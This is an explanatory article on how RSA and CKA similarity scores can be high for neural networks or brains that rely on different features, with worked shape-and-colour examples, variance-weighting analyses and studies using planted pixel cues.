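# High representational similarity scores reached through different underlying features

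## What similarity scores compare

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure the internal similarity of two information-processing systems, such as two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a brain and a network. Both methods compare the activity that a shared set of inputs produces in each system and summarize the similarity as a single number. Neuroscientists introduced RSA in 2008 to relate brain recordings to one another and to computational models, and machine-learning researchers took up CKA in 2019 to compare the layers of neural networks. A high score means that the two systems arrange the inputs in a similar way, but they may still pick out different properties of those inputs. Systems that pick out the same properties can also receive a low score.

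### Representations and features

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. An input such as a photograph produces a number, called an activation, in every unit, and the photograph's representation in a given layer is the pattern of activations across that layer. A representation in a brain region is likewise a pattern of activity across whatever researchers can record there, such as single neurons or the voxels of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), small blocks of tissue whose signal averages over the cells inside them. For the calculations, researchers put the patterns into a table. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, uses the standard layout of one row per input and one column per unit.

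A feature is a property of the input that a system may encode in its representations and use. A photograph of a cat contains an outline with pointed ears and a patch of fur, and either is usually enough to identify the animal. A classifier trained on labelled photographs can therefore reach the right answers through shape, texture, or some mixture. Researchers have found that convolutional networks (for years the standard design for image recognition) leaned towards texture when trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from December 2021, discusses that finding as a case of AI systems learning a different abstraction from people, who find shape the more natural cue. The finding is old and concerns image classifiers of that period, but it illustrates how two systems can both answer "cat" using different features.

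Shortcut features predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the intended task. If every cat photograph in a training set carried the same photographer's watermark, a network could learn to detect the watermark and learn nothing about cats. Texture is a borderline case because fur is part of a cat, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted the classifier to recognise. Experimenters avoid this ambiguity by planting shortcuts themselves. In *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) add an artificial cue to the training data that gives away the label. The cue is always correct for one group of models, random for another, and correct on a fixed percentage of examples for further groups. The groups should then differ in how much they depend on the cue, and the experimenters know which group is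 which before they compute any score.

### RSA step by step

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea behind RSA, which predates the name, to Shepard and Chipman's 1970 work on "second-order isomorphism". This approach compares the relations among a set of objects in one system with the relations among the same objects in another. An object's representations in the two systems don't have to resemble each other.

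Suppose a researcher wants to compare a region of the human visual cortex with one layer of an image classifier. The procedure is:

1. Show both systems the same images, and record the pattern of activity that each image produces in each system.
2. Within each system separately, compute how far apart the patterns are for every pair of images. A common measure of distance is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. As the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains on its page about the method, this gives 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfectly anticorrelated ones.
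3. Put the distances into a table with one row and one column per image. This is the dissimilarity matrix. Its diagonal is all zeros, because each image is at distance zero from itself, and its upper half mirrors its lower half.
4. Take the lower half of each system's matrix, write it out as a list, and correlate the two lists. The correlation is the RSA score.

N images form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a study of human object recognition, used 24 object conditions, so each of its tables held 276 distinct distances. It built these tables from fMRI, electrical recordings at the scalp and the layers of a convolutional network, and compared them with Spearman correlation, which depends only on the rank order of the distances. A perfect score therefore requires the two systems to rank the pairs in the same order,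 but the distances themselves can differ.

These tables describe what neuroscientists call the representational geometry. If we treat each pattern as a point in a space with one axis per unit or voxel, the geometry is the arrangement of those points, captured by the distances between them. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the distance matrix as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down. A region where all animals lie close together and far from all tools has a different geometry from one where small things lie far from large things.

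An fMRI scan of a region may yield a few hundred voxels, while a network layer may have many thousands of units, and no unit corresponds to any particular voxel. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to get around this lack of correspondence, which also arises between two people, two species, or two ways of recording the same brain. Researchers can try to estimate a mapping from voxels to units, but this can be difficult and generally takes a separate set of experimental data (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, *Representational geometry*, 2013). Dissimilarity matrices can be compared without a mapping because their rows and columns stand for the same images, in the same order, however different the systems are.

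For the same reason, RSA does not need a brain recording. It can use any procedure that gives a distance for each pair of images, including people's explicit judgments of how dissimilar two images are and how often they confuse them. Researchers can also infer how people represent images from a simpler task. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, participants saw three images at a time and picked the odd one out.

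### CKA

CKA also compares tables of relations between inputs, but it fills them with similarities instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the study of neural networks. (For its simplest version the arithmetic was already decades old: statisticians knew it as the RV coefficient.)

Let X be the table of activations for one system, with n rows for the n inputs and one column per unit, and let Y be the table for the other system on the same n inputs. The numbers of columns may differ. First centre both tables, which means subtracting from each column its own average, so that every unit has mean zero across the inputs. Linear CKA is then

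CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F )

where Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix.

Each entry of YᵀX is, up to a constant factor, the covariance between a unit in one system and a unit in the other, which measures how strongly their activations rise and fall together over the inputs. The numerator squares these covariances and sums them over all such pairs. The denominator rescales the result using the same comparison of each system with itself.

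Kornblith and colleagues show that ‖YᵀX‖²_F, a sum over pairs of units, can also be computed by comparing pairs of inputs. The matrix XXᵀ has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' patterns, which measures how similarly the first system represents them. YYᵀ holds the same for the second system. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the products gives ‖YᵀX‖²_F. Because it compares similarities between inputs, CKA belongs to the same family as RSA. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, with each treated as one long vector. The score runs from 0 to 1. It reaches 1 when the similarity matrices are identical apart from a scale factor, and it is 0 only when every unit in one system is uncorrelated with every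 unit in the other.

Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different similarity function, such as one that gives more weight to small distances. Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments. They argued for CKA mainly because it could find the matching layers in networks that started training from different random values, which earlier scores failed to do.

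### Rotation and scale

Linear CKA stays the same when all of a system's patterns are rotated together, or when every activation is multiplied by the same positive number. Kornblith and colleagues wanted both properties. Rotation here includes reflection, so reordering the units of a layer counts as a rotation. The order of units is arbitrary, since one training run can develop a detector in unit 12 and another can develop the same detector in unit 300. A score that dropped when units were reordered would therefore reflect meaningless differences. Rotation also preserves every distance between inputs, and in simple cases it doesn't affect how a network learns.

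Overall scale is irrelevant because a scanner's signal and a network's activations have no common unit of measurement. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* uses the analogy of comparing the street layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. São Paulo is far larger, but the difference in size does not show whether the layouts differ.

RSA has the same two properties if the distances in step 2 are Euclidean. Rotation doesn't change those distances, and rescaling multiplies them all by one factor, which the final correlation removes. Another popular distance, 1 minus correlation, is unaffected by uniform rescaling or by reordering the units, but some rotations change it because a correlation first subtracts the average activation across units from each pattern. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues therefore list RSA in its original form as not invariant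 to rotation, but note that this depends on the distance used.

RSA and CKA are both sensitive to stretching, in which some directions of activity grow and others shrink. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should be sensitive to it, even though the next layer of a network could undo any such stretch by adjusting its weights, leaving the output unchanged. They prove that a score that ignores all stretching gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also observe that networks trained from different starting points develop similar large directions of activity, so the relative size of directions carries useful information. The drawback is that RSA and CKA depend heavily on the largest directions of activity, whether or not the system makes much use of them.

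### Three meanings of "alike"

When a paper reports that two systems are similar, it may have any of three things in mind.

RSA and CKA measure how closely the geometries of two systems' representations match on the tested inputs. They measure this reliably, although noise and the choice of distance can affect the scores.

Two models with a high similarity score may rely on the same features, but testing this requires changing a feature and comparing how the models respond. For example, replacing the texture of a cat's fur with elephant skin in an image will change the answer of a classifier that relies on texture, but not of one that relies on shape.

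Two models may also have the same input-output behaviour, meaning that they give the same answers to the same inputs. This comparison also depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Two classifiers can agree on every ordinary photograph because those photographs are easy, but disagree on unusual ones.

Similarity in representation and similarity in behaviour are less closely linked than one might expect. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the only safe inference between the two is that networks which behave differently must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. Networks that behave alike may have quite different representations, and a high representational score does not guarantee similar behaviour. Because there is no general ground truth for similarity between models, the benchmark by Klabunde,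 Wald and colleagues tests separately whether a measure tracks differences in output and whether it can distinguish models that rely on different features.

Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, note that when the noise is equal in all directions, the full distance matrix captures what any linear readout could extract from the representation. But the matrix records only how far apart the inputs are. If cats are far from trucks in both systems, a readout can separate them in both, and the distance is the same whether fur or outline produced it. Muttenthaler and colleagues have the same reservation about similarity methods in general, and they leave open how to assess whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

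Similarity scores can lead to two kinds of error. A false match is a high score between systems that rely on different features, such as a shape-based and a texture-based classifier tested on animals whose shapes and textures vary together. A false mismatch is a low score between systems that compute the same thing, or that differ only in some component with little effect on what they do. In both cases, the score measures the geometry correctly, and the error is in treating it as a measure of features or function.

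### The natural abstraction hypothesis

False matches matter most where researchers use the scores to argue that people and machines share concepts. John Wentworth set out the best-known claim of this kind in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that compact summaries capture most of what matters about physical systems at a distance, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, such as trees and cars, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth argues that if this is true, it would be much simpler to align AI systems with what people want, because human values concern such concepts.

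Similarity scores seem to test the last part directly. A commenter on Wentworth's post proposes recording a person's neural activity and an AI system's internal activity for the same concepts, then checking whether their geometries are similar. To the extent that they are, the commenter argues, the person and the AI probably have highly similar concept systems. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's programme, quotes a neuroscience survey that reports surprising similarity between the representations in brains and in high-performing networks.

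*Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* tested more than 200 networks alongside macaques, children and adults on visual matching tasks of increasing abstraction. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices diverged further from those of adults. RSA nevertheless showed that the networks shared internal structure with every human group, which the paper takes as a sign of "overlapping abstraction". It bases this conclusion on representational geometry, despite the divergence in behaviour.

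## How different features can produce the same score

RSA and CKA compare systems by first reducing each one to a table of distances or similarities between inputs. Any two systems with the same table get a perfect score, regardless of what produced it. Klabunde and colleagues state the general rule that changing a representation without changing its table leaves the score unchanged. The meaning of a perfect score therefore depends on how different two systems can be and still share a table.

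In linear algebra, two sets of patterns have the same table of dot products exactly when some rotation or reflection turns one set into the other, a result that *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) applies to neural codes. The table therefore preserves the whole arrangement of the patterns relative to one another, but not which neurons produced it or what the inputs looked like.

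### Losing the neurons and losing the feature

A rotation can move a shape detector to another unit or spread it across fifty units. For many purposes this is harmless, because a linear readout can recover shape in either case.

A difference in underlying features matters more if the question is how a system organises its computation. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) argues that networks with quite different internal organisation can get indistinguishable similarity scores. The paper proposes mapping the neurons as well as the stimuli, placing neurons near one another if they respond to the same stimuli. The arrangement of the stimuli can look much the same in two networks even if the neurons in one fall into separate groups with distinct preferences and the preferences of those in the other vary continuously.

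Losing information about what the inputs looked like is the more serious problem for determining whether two systems share a feature. Even a record of every neuron's response to every test image would not be enough to tell, as a small example shows.

### Shape and colour

Suppose system A has a single unit that outputs +1 for round items and −1 for square ones, whatever their colour. System B also has a single unit, which outputs +1 for red items and −1 for blue ones, whatever their shape.

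If both systems receive two round red items and two square blue ones, both units output +1, +1, −1, −1. In each system, the distance is 0 between items of the same kind and 2 between items of different kinds. The dissimilarity matrices are identical, so RSA and CKA are both 1.

Now replace the items with one of each combination: round red, round blue, square red and square blue. A outputs +1, +1, −1, −1 and B outputs +1, −1, +1, −1. The distances are:

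| Pair of items | Distance in A | Distance in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| round red, round blue | 0 | 2 |
| round red, square red | 2 | 0 |
| round red, square blue | 2 | 2 |
| round blue, square red | 2 | 2 |
| round blue, square blue | 2 | 0 |
| square red, square blue | 0 | 2 |

The products of the two outputs for each item add up to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The numerator of CKA is the square of this sum, so CKA is 0. The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns of distances, which is −0.5.

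The negative value is an artefact of having so few items. With only one item of each kind, any two items that match in shape must differ in colour, so a small distance in A always goes with a large one in B. With more items of each kind, some pairs match in both shape and colour. For m items of each kind, the correlation is −1/(4m − 2), which is −0.17 for m = 2 and −0.03 for m = 10, and tends to 0 as m grows. CKA is 0 for every m.

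Neither system changed between the two tests. The scores of 1 and roughly 0 both correctly describe the geometry on the items tested, but only the crossed items show that A and B detect different things. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth argue formally that equal tables on a finite set of test stimuli do not establish that a rotation relates the two representations on the full range of stimuli. They add that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate a difference.

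In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the situation in the first test a second-order confound, meaning that the distances between items on one feature correlate with their distances on another. They also show that two systems can transform their inputs through very different mathematical functions and still reach nearly the same geometry.

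Two features can produce a second-order confound without having anything in common. If the round items in a set are red, the square ones blue and the triangular ones green, a system that encodes shape and places the three categories at equal distances will match a system that does the same with colour. The direction of the relationship doesn't matter either. If the largest objects in a set are also the darkest, one system can encode size and the other brightness, and the distances will still agree.

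### Partial confounds

Real stimulus sets rarely tie two features together perfectly, so it helps to know what happens in between. Let x be A's outputs and y be B's outputs, each centred so that its average over the items is zero. With one unit per system, the matrices in the formula for linear CKA shrink to single numbers:

CKA = (xᵀy)² / (xᵀx · yᵀy) = r²

where r is the ordinary correlation between the two features across the items. The same result holds if A spreads shape over a thousand units, provided that nothing else affects them. It is a special case of the identity from Kornblith and colleagues that turns a comparison of similarity tables into a sum of squared products between units.

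Suppose a set of 40 items contains 19 round red, 19 square blue, one round blue and one square red. Shape and colour agree on 38 of the 40, so their correlation is 0.9. This gives a CKA of 0.81, compared with 1 if there were no exceptions. RSA on the same items is 0.805. A reader who saw either score without knowing how the systems worked might well conclude that they had learned almost the same thing.

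Squaring also makes weak confounds fairly harmless. A correlation of 0.5 contributes only 0.25, and one of 0.2 contributes 0.04. A correlation of −0.9 gives 0.81, the same as 0.9, which is sensible because the sign a unit uses to represent "round" is arbitrary.

The inputs can raise the score even when neither system has learned any features. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels produce nearly the same activations in most networks, trained or not, so both systems' similarity tables partly reflect similarities already present in the images. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) treats these input similarities as a confounder that can make even random networks with different behaviour score as alike, and proposes a version of CKA that adjusts for them. On the first layer of some standard image networks, using 20 photographs, the adjusted score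 was 0.43 for two random networks and 0.72 for a pretrained network and a fine-tuned one. The adjusted scores put the pairs in the expected order, but the sample was small and 0.43 is still well above zero.

### Do hard tasks remove the ambiguity?

The shape and colour systems are very simple, and networks that solve difficult tasks might have less freedom in which features they use. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) develop this view mathematically in *Contravariance Theory*. They start from the premise that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions of limited size are more likely to resemble each other.

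Yamins and Nayebi prove two main results for networks with either of two common activation functions. First, if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activity into the other's at two adjacent layers, then every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task uses has its own counterpart in the other network, up to a rescaling. They measure a task's difficulty by how many such units a layer needs to solve it. Second, if two minimal networks (roughly, those with no redundant units) match at a late layer, they also match at the earlier layers, except for a negligible set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real brains and trained networks satisfy the assumptions about minimality and learning.

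If the assumptions hold, networks that match loosely must also match unit by unit, so the loss of neuron identity matters less than it first appears. The theorems help less with identifying the feature a unit detects, because they define a match over the task's inputs. If those inputs are two round red items and two square blue ones, A's unit and B's unit match perfectly even though one detects shape and the other colour. A hard task helps to the extent that it includes inputs on which the candidate features differ. A large and varied task probably includes many, but a network can still use a feature that predicts the answer throughout the training data, however hard the task is in other ways.

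### When one component dominates

So far each system has encoded a single feature. Real systems encode many at once, and the scores don't weight them equally. Kornblith and colleagues show this by breaking each system's activity into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of activity ranked by how much of the variance each accounts for. Linear CKA then becomes

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

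where λᵢ is the variance of component i in the first system, μⱼ is the variance of component j in the second, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two components across the inputs. Each squared correlation counts in proportion to the product of the two variances.

Suppose that each of two image classifiers has one large component with variance share p and one small component with share q. The large component is the same in both and encodes the outline of the animal. The small one encodes ear shape in the first classifier and a photographer's watermark in the second, and the stimuli are such that outline, ears and watermark are all uncorrelated. The only term that survives in the numerator is the outline matched with itself, which contributes p · p. Each square root in the denominator is √(p² + q²). So

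CKA = p² / (p² + q²)

With p = 0.50 and q = 0.05, the score is 0.25 / 0.2525, or 0.99. If the classifiers instead share only the small component and have unrelated large ones, the numerator is q² and the score is 0.01. In both cases, the classifiers share one feature and differ in the other.

Only the ratio of the two shares matters, and squaring exaggerates it:

| Large share ÷ small share | CKA if only the large component is common to both | CKA if only the small component is common to both |
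| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the example, p and q account for only 55% of the variance. How much the other 45% affects the score depends on how concentrated it is. If it consists of 100 equal components that are unrelated across the two systems, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.98. If it is a single unrelated component, the score falls to 0.55. A high CKA therefore means that the systems agree on most of their largest components, at least for the inputs tested.

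RSA behaves similarly, though the details depend on the researcher's choices. If the features are yes-or-no and a large stimulus set contains every combination equally often, RSA with squared Euclidean distances and ordinary correlation gives the same score, p²/(p² + q²). Spearman correlation gives 0.80 however small q becomes, because ranking the distances discards the sizes of the differences between them, and the small component still determines the order among pairs that the large one leaves tied. This is lower than 0.99 but still high for two systems that differ in half of their features.

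### Variance is not importance

This weighting is reasonable when the features that account for the most variance also matter most to the task, as they sometimes do. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on photographs in ten classes, the activity the networks shared was mainly in the large components. In the last layer before the output, this shared activity spanned about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

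But nothing guarantees this. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, keep the two ideas apart by defining each separately. The computational role of a feature is what it contributes to the output once the network has worked out its value. Its variance share is how well one can predict the representation from the value of that feature alone, using linear regression:

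R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the value of the feature for input x, φ(x) is the network's centred representation of x, W is the best linear predictor, and E is the average over inputs. The formula does not include the output. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to produce an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs, so that both had the same role. They found that the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance even when both outputs were accurate.

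A small component can have a large effect because the next layer multiplies each component by a weight before using it. A component with a tenth of another's variance is typically about a third as large, so a weight 3.2 times as big makes up the difference. The watermark in the example above could therefore influence the second classifier's answer as much as the outline does, even though the two classifiers have a CKA score of 0.99.

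*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which Ding and colleagues deleted low-variance components from a representation. CKA barely changed, even when the deletion significantly reduced how accurately a simple classifier could read out the answer. Davari and colleagues also prove that the opposite error is possible, since shifting part of the data can drastically lower CKA without affecting what a network does.

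Redundant units alone can produce this false mismatch. Suppose two systems both encode shape and colour. The first has ten identical units for shape and one for colour, and the second has one for shape and ten for colour. Having ten identical units for a feature multiplies its variance by ten. On an equal mix of the four kinds of item, CKA is (10 · 1 + 1 · 10) / (10² + 1²), or 0.20, even though a linear readout could recover both features perfectly from either system.

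Yamins and Nayebi make this point more generally when discussing their own theorems. Two networks can have exactly the same set of units, in different numbers of copies, and end up with arbitrarily different tables. They show that one can split a table into a core that reflects the task and a remainder that comes from redundancy, and that the remainder can dominate the raw score. In neuroscience, electrodes that happen to sample one kind of neuron more than another have the same effect as extra copies, so a low score between a brain region and a model might reflect where the electrodes were placed.

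### What no comparison of representations can detect

The examples so far concern what a system encodes, but systems can also encode the same things and use them differently. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) proves that a class of measures, including RSA and CKA, cannot in general detect these differences in use.

Sweeney defines a measure as "representation-only" if it depends only on two systems' representations of a shared set of inputs, and not on their errors or on gradients, the changes that training would make to their weights. CKA meets the definition because its formula uses only the two tables of activations. RSA also meets it because it correlates two lists of distances, which can be computed from the activations. For example, if K is a system's table of dot products, the squared Euclidean distance between inputs a and b is K_aa + K_bb − 2K_ab. Other distances, such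 as 1 minus correlation, also use only the activations.

The theorem says that for any representation-only measure there are two tasks with identical representations but completely unrelated updates to the final layer. The proof constructs such a pair:

1. Two classification tasks use the same encoder, so every input has the same representation in both. One task might sort images into cats and dogs, and the other into trucks and ships.
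2. The tasks share a final layer, but each has its own block of outputs. During one task, the network assigns zero probability to the labels of the other.
3. For a single example, the update to the final layer is the product of two vectors: the activation a, and the error e, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer.
4. The dot product between an update from one task and an update from the other is (a · a′)(e · e′). The two errors have their nonzero entries in different blocks, so e · e′ = 0 and the whole product is 0.

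Sweeney's head Fisher alignment score measures how similarly two tasks would change the final layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 for this pair of tasks and 1 when we compare either task with itself. RSA and CKA are 1 in both cases because the representations are identical, so no formula can convert a CKA score into head Fisher alignment. Sweeney confirmed the gap between RSA and head Fisher alignment numerically with 5 to 100 labels per task.

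The construction depends on the separate output blocks. If the network spread its probabilities over all the labels at once, tasks with different labels could have related errors. The theorem also shows only that the problem can arise, not how often it does. In Sweeney's tests on small networks, CKA closely tracked the similarity of updates to the full network, with a correlation of 0.90 across 30 pairs of tasks. On a larger image model, CKA's correlation with final-layer alignment was only 0.43.

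Crossing shape with colour separated systems A and B, but no choice of stimuli can separate Sweeney's two tasks, because they have the same representation of every possible input. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the labels or the errors. One of Sweeney's experiments with language models shows why this matters in practice. It aimed to choose which of several datasets would best prepare a model for a new task. All the tasks used the same prompt and differed only in the word that counted as the answer, so the activations were identical. Choosing by activations alone picked the best dataset 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors picked it 66.7% of the time.

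## Experiments with planted shortcut cues

The shape and colour detectors are toy examples, and the same kind of accidental match might not occur between large networks trained on photographs, or between such a network and a brain. Dujmović and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Bristol, ran four studies to test whether it can. The first used a pair of mathematical functions, and the other three compared networks trained on photographs with another network, with macaques and with people. In those three studies, the researchers planted a cue in the images, a pixel or small patch whose position indicates the category. This let them train networks that demonstrably relied on something irrelevant to the objects, and then check whether RSA detected this.

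### Two known functions

Study 1 uses points instead of images. Each object is a point with two coordinates, which stand for two unspecified properties. Dataset A contains birds and bicycles, and dataset B contains dogs and airplanes. Each dataset has 100 points in two clusters of 50.

Two systems represent these points. The similarity between the representations of points x and y is

k₁(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

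in the first system and

k₂(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

in the second. The first function, called a radial-basis kernel, depends only on the straight-line distance between the points, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as they move apart. The second, the cosine kernel, depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. A kernel gives the dot product of two representations without anyone having to write the representations down. This is convenient here because the radial-basis kernel corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions, while the cosine kernel simply moves every point onto a circle of radius 1.

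Dujmović and colleagues computed both kernels for every pair of points and correlated the two tables. The correlation was high for dataset A and low for B, although the functions were the same for both datasets.

The positions of the clusters explain the difference. In dataset A the centres are at (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 units apart and lie in directions from the origin that differ by 76 degrees. Points in the same cluster are close together and lie in nearly the same direction, so distance and angle group the points in the same way. In dataset B the centres are at (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 units apart but lie in exactly the same direction, so the cosine kernel barely separates the clusters. The two kernels also give different results within the clusters. Points around (1, 1) are close together but can lie in very different directions. Points around (8, 8) are typically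 several units apart but lie in much the same direction.

Dujmović and colleagues use this example to introduce two terms. A mimic effect is a high similarity score between systems that process their inputs differently or encode different features. A modulation effect is a change in the score between the same two systems when the test stimuli change.

They acknowledge that they picked the functions and clusters to get this result. Both functions also use the same two coordinates, so Study 1 is about different ways of processing the same information, while the later studies deal with systems that use different information.

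### A pixel that gives away the category

Study 2 used VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of adjustable weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs, ships and airplanes. Each category has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The normal networks learned the categories from the ordinary photographs. The others learned from copies in which the researchers had added a single pixel to each image as a cue to its category, always in the same place for images of the same category.

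The positions of the ten pixels were the main experimental variable. For the most important condition, the researchers chose them as follows:

1. Show a normal network 100 test images from each category, and record the activity in its last convolutional layer.
2. For every two categories, take the median distance between an image of one and an image of the other, using 1 minus correlation. Ten categories give 45 of these distances, which serve as the target.
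3. Place ten points at random on the image area, one per category. Compute the 45 distances between the points, and rank-correlate them with the target. Keep any layout that scores above 0.70.
4. Nudge the points until the correlation exceeds 0.90.

The resulting layout is a rough map of the normal network's geometry. If that network represents dogs and cats similarly and ships very differently, the dog pixel will be near the cat pixel and far from the ship pixel. The researchers expected a network that detects the pixel to represent nearby positions similarly, so that its geometry would resemble the layout. For two comparison conditions, they ran the same search for layouts with near-zero correlation and layouts with negative correlation. They made ten layouts of each kind and trained networks on all of them.

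Accuracy showed which feature each network relied on. The normal networks did equally well with and without the pixel, so they were ignoring it. The pixel networks classified images perfectly when the pixel was present but fell to near chance (10% for ten categories) without it, so they had learned almost nothing usable about dogs or ships. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which networks also learned to classify photographs by an added pixel, even one that people could hardly see.

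RSA gave different results. On test images that contained the pixel, networks trained on the positively correlated layouts scored about as high against the normal networks as two normal networks score against each other. Networks trained on uncorrelated layouts scored much lower, and those trained on negatively correlated layouts lower still. On images without the pixel, all three kinds of pixel network scored low, with no detectable difference between them.

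The near-ceiling score is the mimic effect, because one network classifies objects and the other detects the position of a dot. In the modulation effect, adding one pixel to each test image raised the score for an already trained pair of networks from low to almost its maximum. All the pixel networks relied on the same kind of cue, so the differences between their scores came from where the researchers placed it.

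Another possible explanation is that the high score is correct. All the networks in Study 2 had first been trained on ImageNet, so the pixel networks might have kept ordinary visual features in the layer being compared and differed only in the classifier on top. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the networks trained on the other two kinds of layout should then have scored high too, and they did not.

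The choice of images probably helped the match. Because CIFAR-10 images of the same category vary a great deal, the researchers computed the scores on the five images per category whose activity was closest to the category's average. Typical images make the differences between categories stand out, and the pixel layout imitated exactly those differences. A random sample might have given a lower score.

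### The macaque comparison

Study 3 replaced the normal network with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques, a region late in the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. The macaques viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Researchers often use these recordings to judge how brain-like a network is, because they are part of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match brain and behavioural data.

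The method was the same, except that the target distances came from the macaques' neural responses. Eight categories give only 28 distances. Networks struggled to learn from a single pixel in such a small dataset, so the researchers used a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels. They also trained the patch networks from scratch, so no ImageNet features could account for a match. This rules out the alternative explanation for Study 2 more firmly than the argument about layouts does.

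The comparison networks were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the unaltered images, a method already known to give a geometry similar to that of macaque IT. The patch networks with positively correlated layouts matched the comparison networks in RSA scores against the macaque data. Those with uncorrelated or negatively correlated layouts scored significantly lower. When the patch was absent, all the patch networks had low RSA scores and their accuracy was around chance.

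The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between the positively correlated patch networks and the normal ones (t(23) = 0.89, p = 0.384). A test on so few networks cannot establish that the two groups were equal. The supplement's second analysis compares all 3,200 images individually (more than five million distances) instead of averaging over categories, and there the patch networks scored higher than the normal ones.

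The macaque comparison has a weakness that Study 2 does not, because only the networks saw the patches. The macaques had seen the original images in an experiment run years earlier by other researchers. In RSA, both systems normally see the same stimuli, so a natural confound such as texture would be visible to both. A small white patch might have changed the macaques' responses very little, as the pixel did for the normal networks in Study 2, but nobody measured its effect. Strictly, the study shows that a network that uses patch positions can reproduce the geometry of a brain's responses to objects.

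### From a search to a category hierarchy

In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers measured the target geometry and then built a cue to fit it, which invites the objection that they rigged the match. The search could adjust 20 coordinates to reproduce the order of 45 distances in Study 2, and 16 to reproduce the order of 28 in Study 3, so its success is not very surprising. No comparable process arranges the textures of natural objects to fit the geometry of a macaque's cortex. Dujmović and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that even if texture and shape both predict an object's category, the distances between textures need not resemble the distances between shapes.

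They answer that natural categories form a hierarchy. Dogs and cats are both animals, while airplanes and ships are both vehicles. Dogs probably resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture. The same could hold for narrower properties. In one of their examples, glossy balloons and light bulbs have similar overall shapes and reflect light in similar ways, while dogs differ from light bulbs in both respects, so shape and reflectance form a second-order confound.

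Study 4 tests whether a hierarchy is enough by itself. It uses an image set common in comparisons of people, macaques and networks, with six categories: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, artificial objects and natural objects. The target was a dissimilarity matrix from fMRI recordings of human IT cortex for 92 of these images. The researchers placed the pixels by hand according to the category tree, instead of using the matrix to position them. In one layout, pixels for inanimate things were near the top of the image and those for animate things near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right. They made five such layouts and, for comparison, also placed the pixels at random.

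Networks trained on the hierarchical layouts were just as similar to human IT as networks trained on natural images (t(28) = 0.46, p = 0.647). Networks trained on the random layouts were significantly less similar. As before, the pixel networks classified almost perfectly with the pixel and failed without it.

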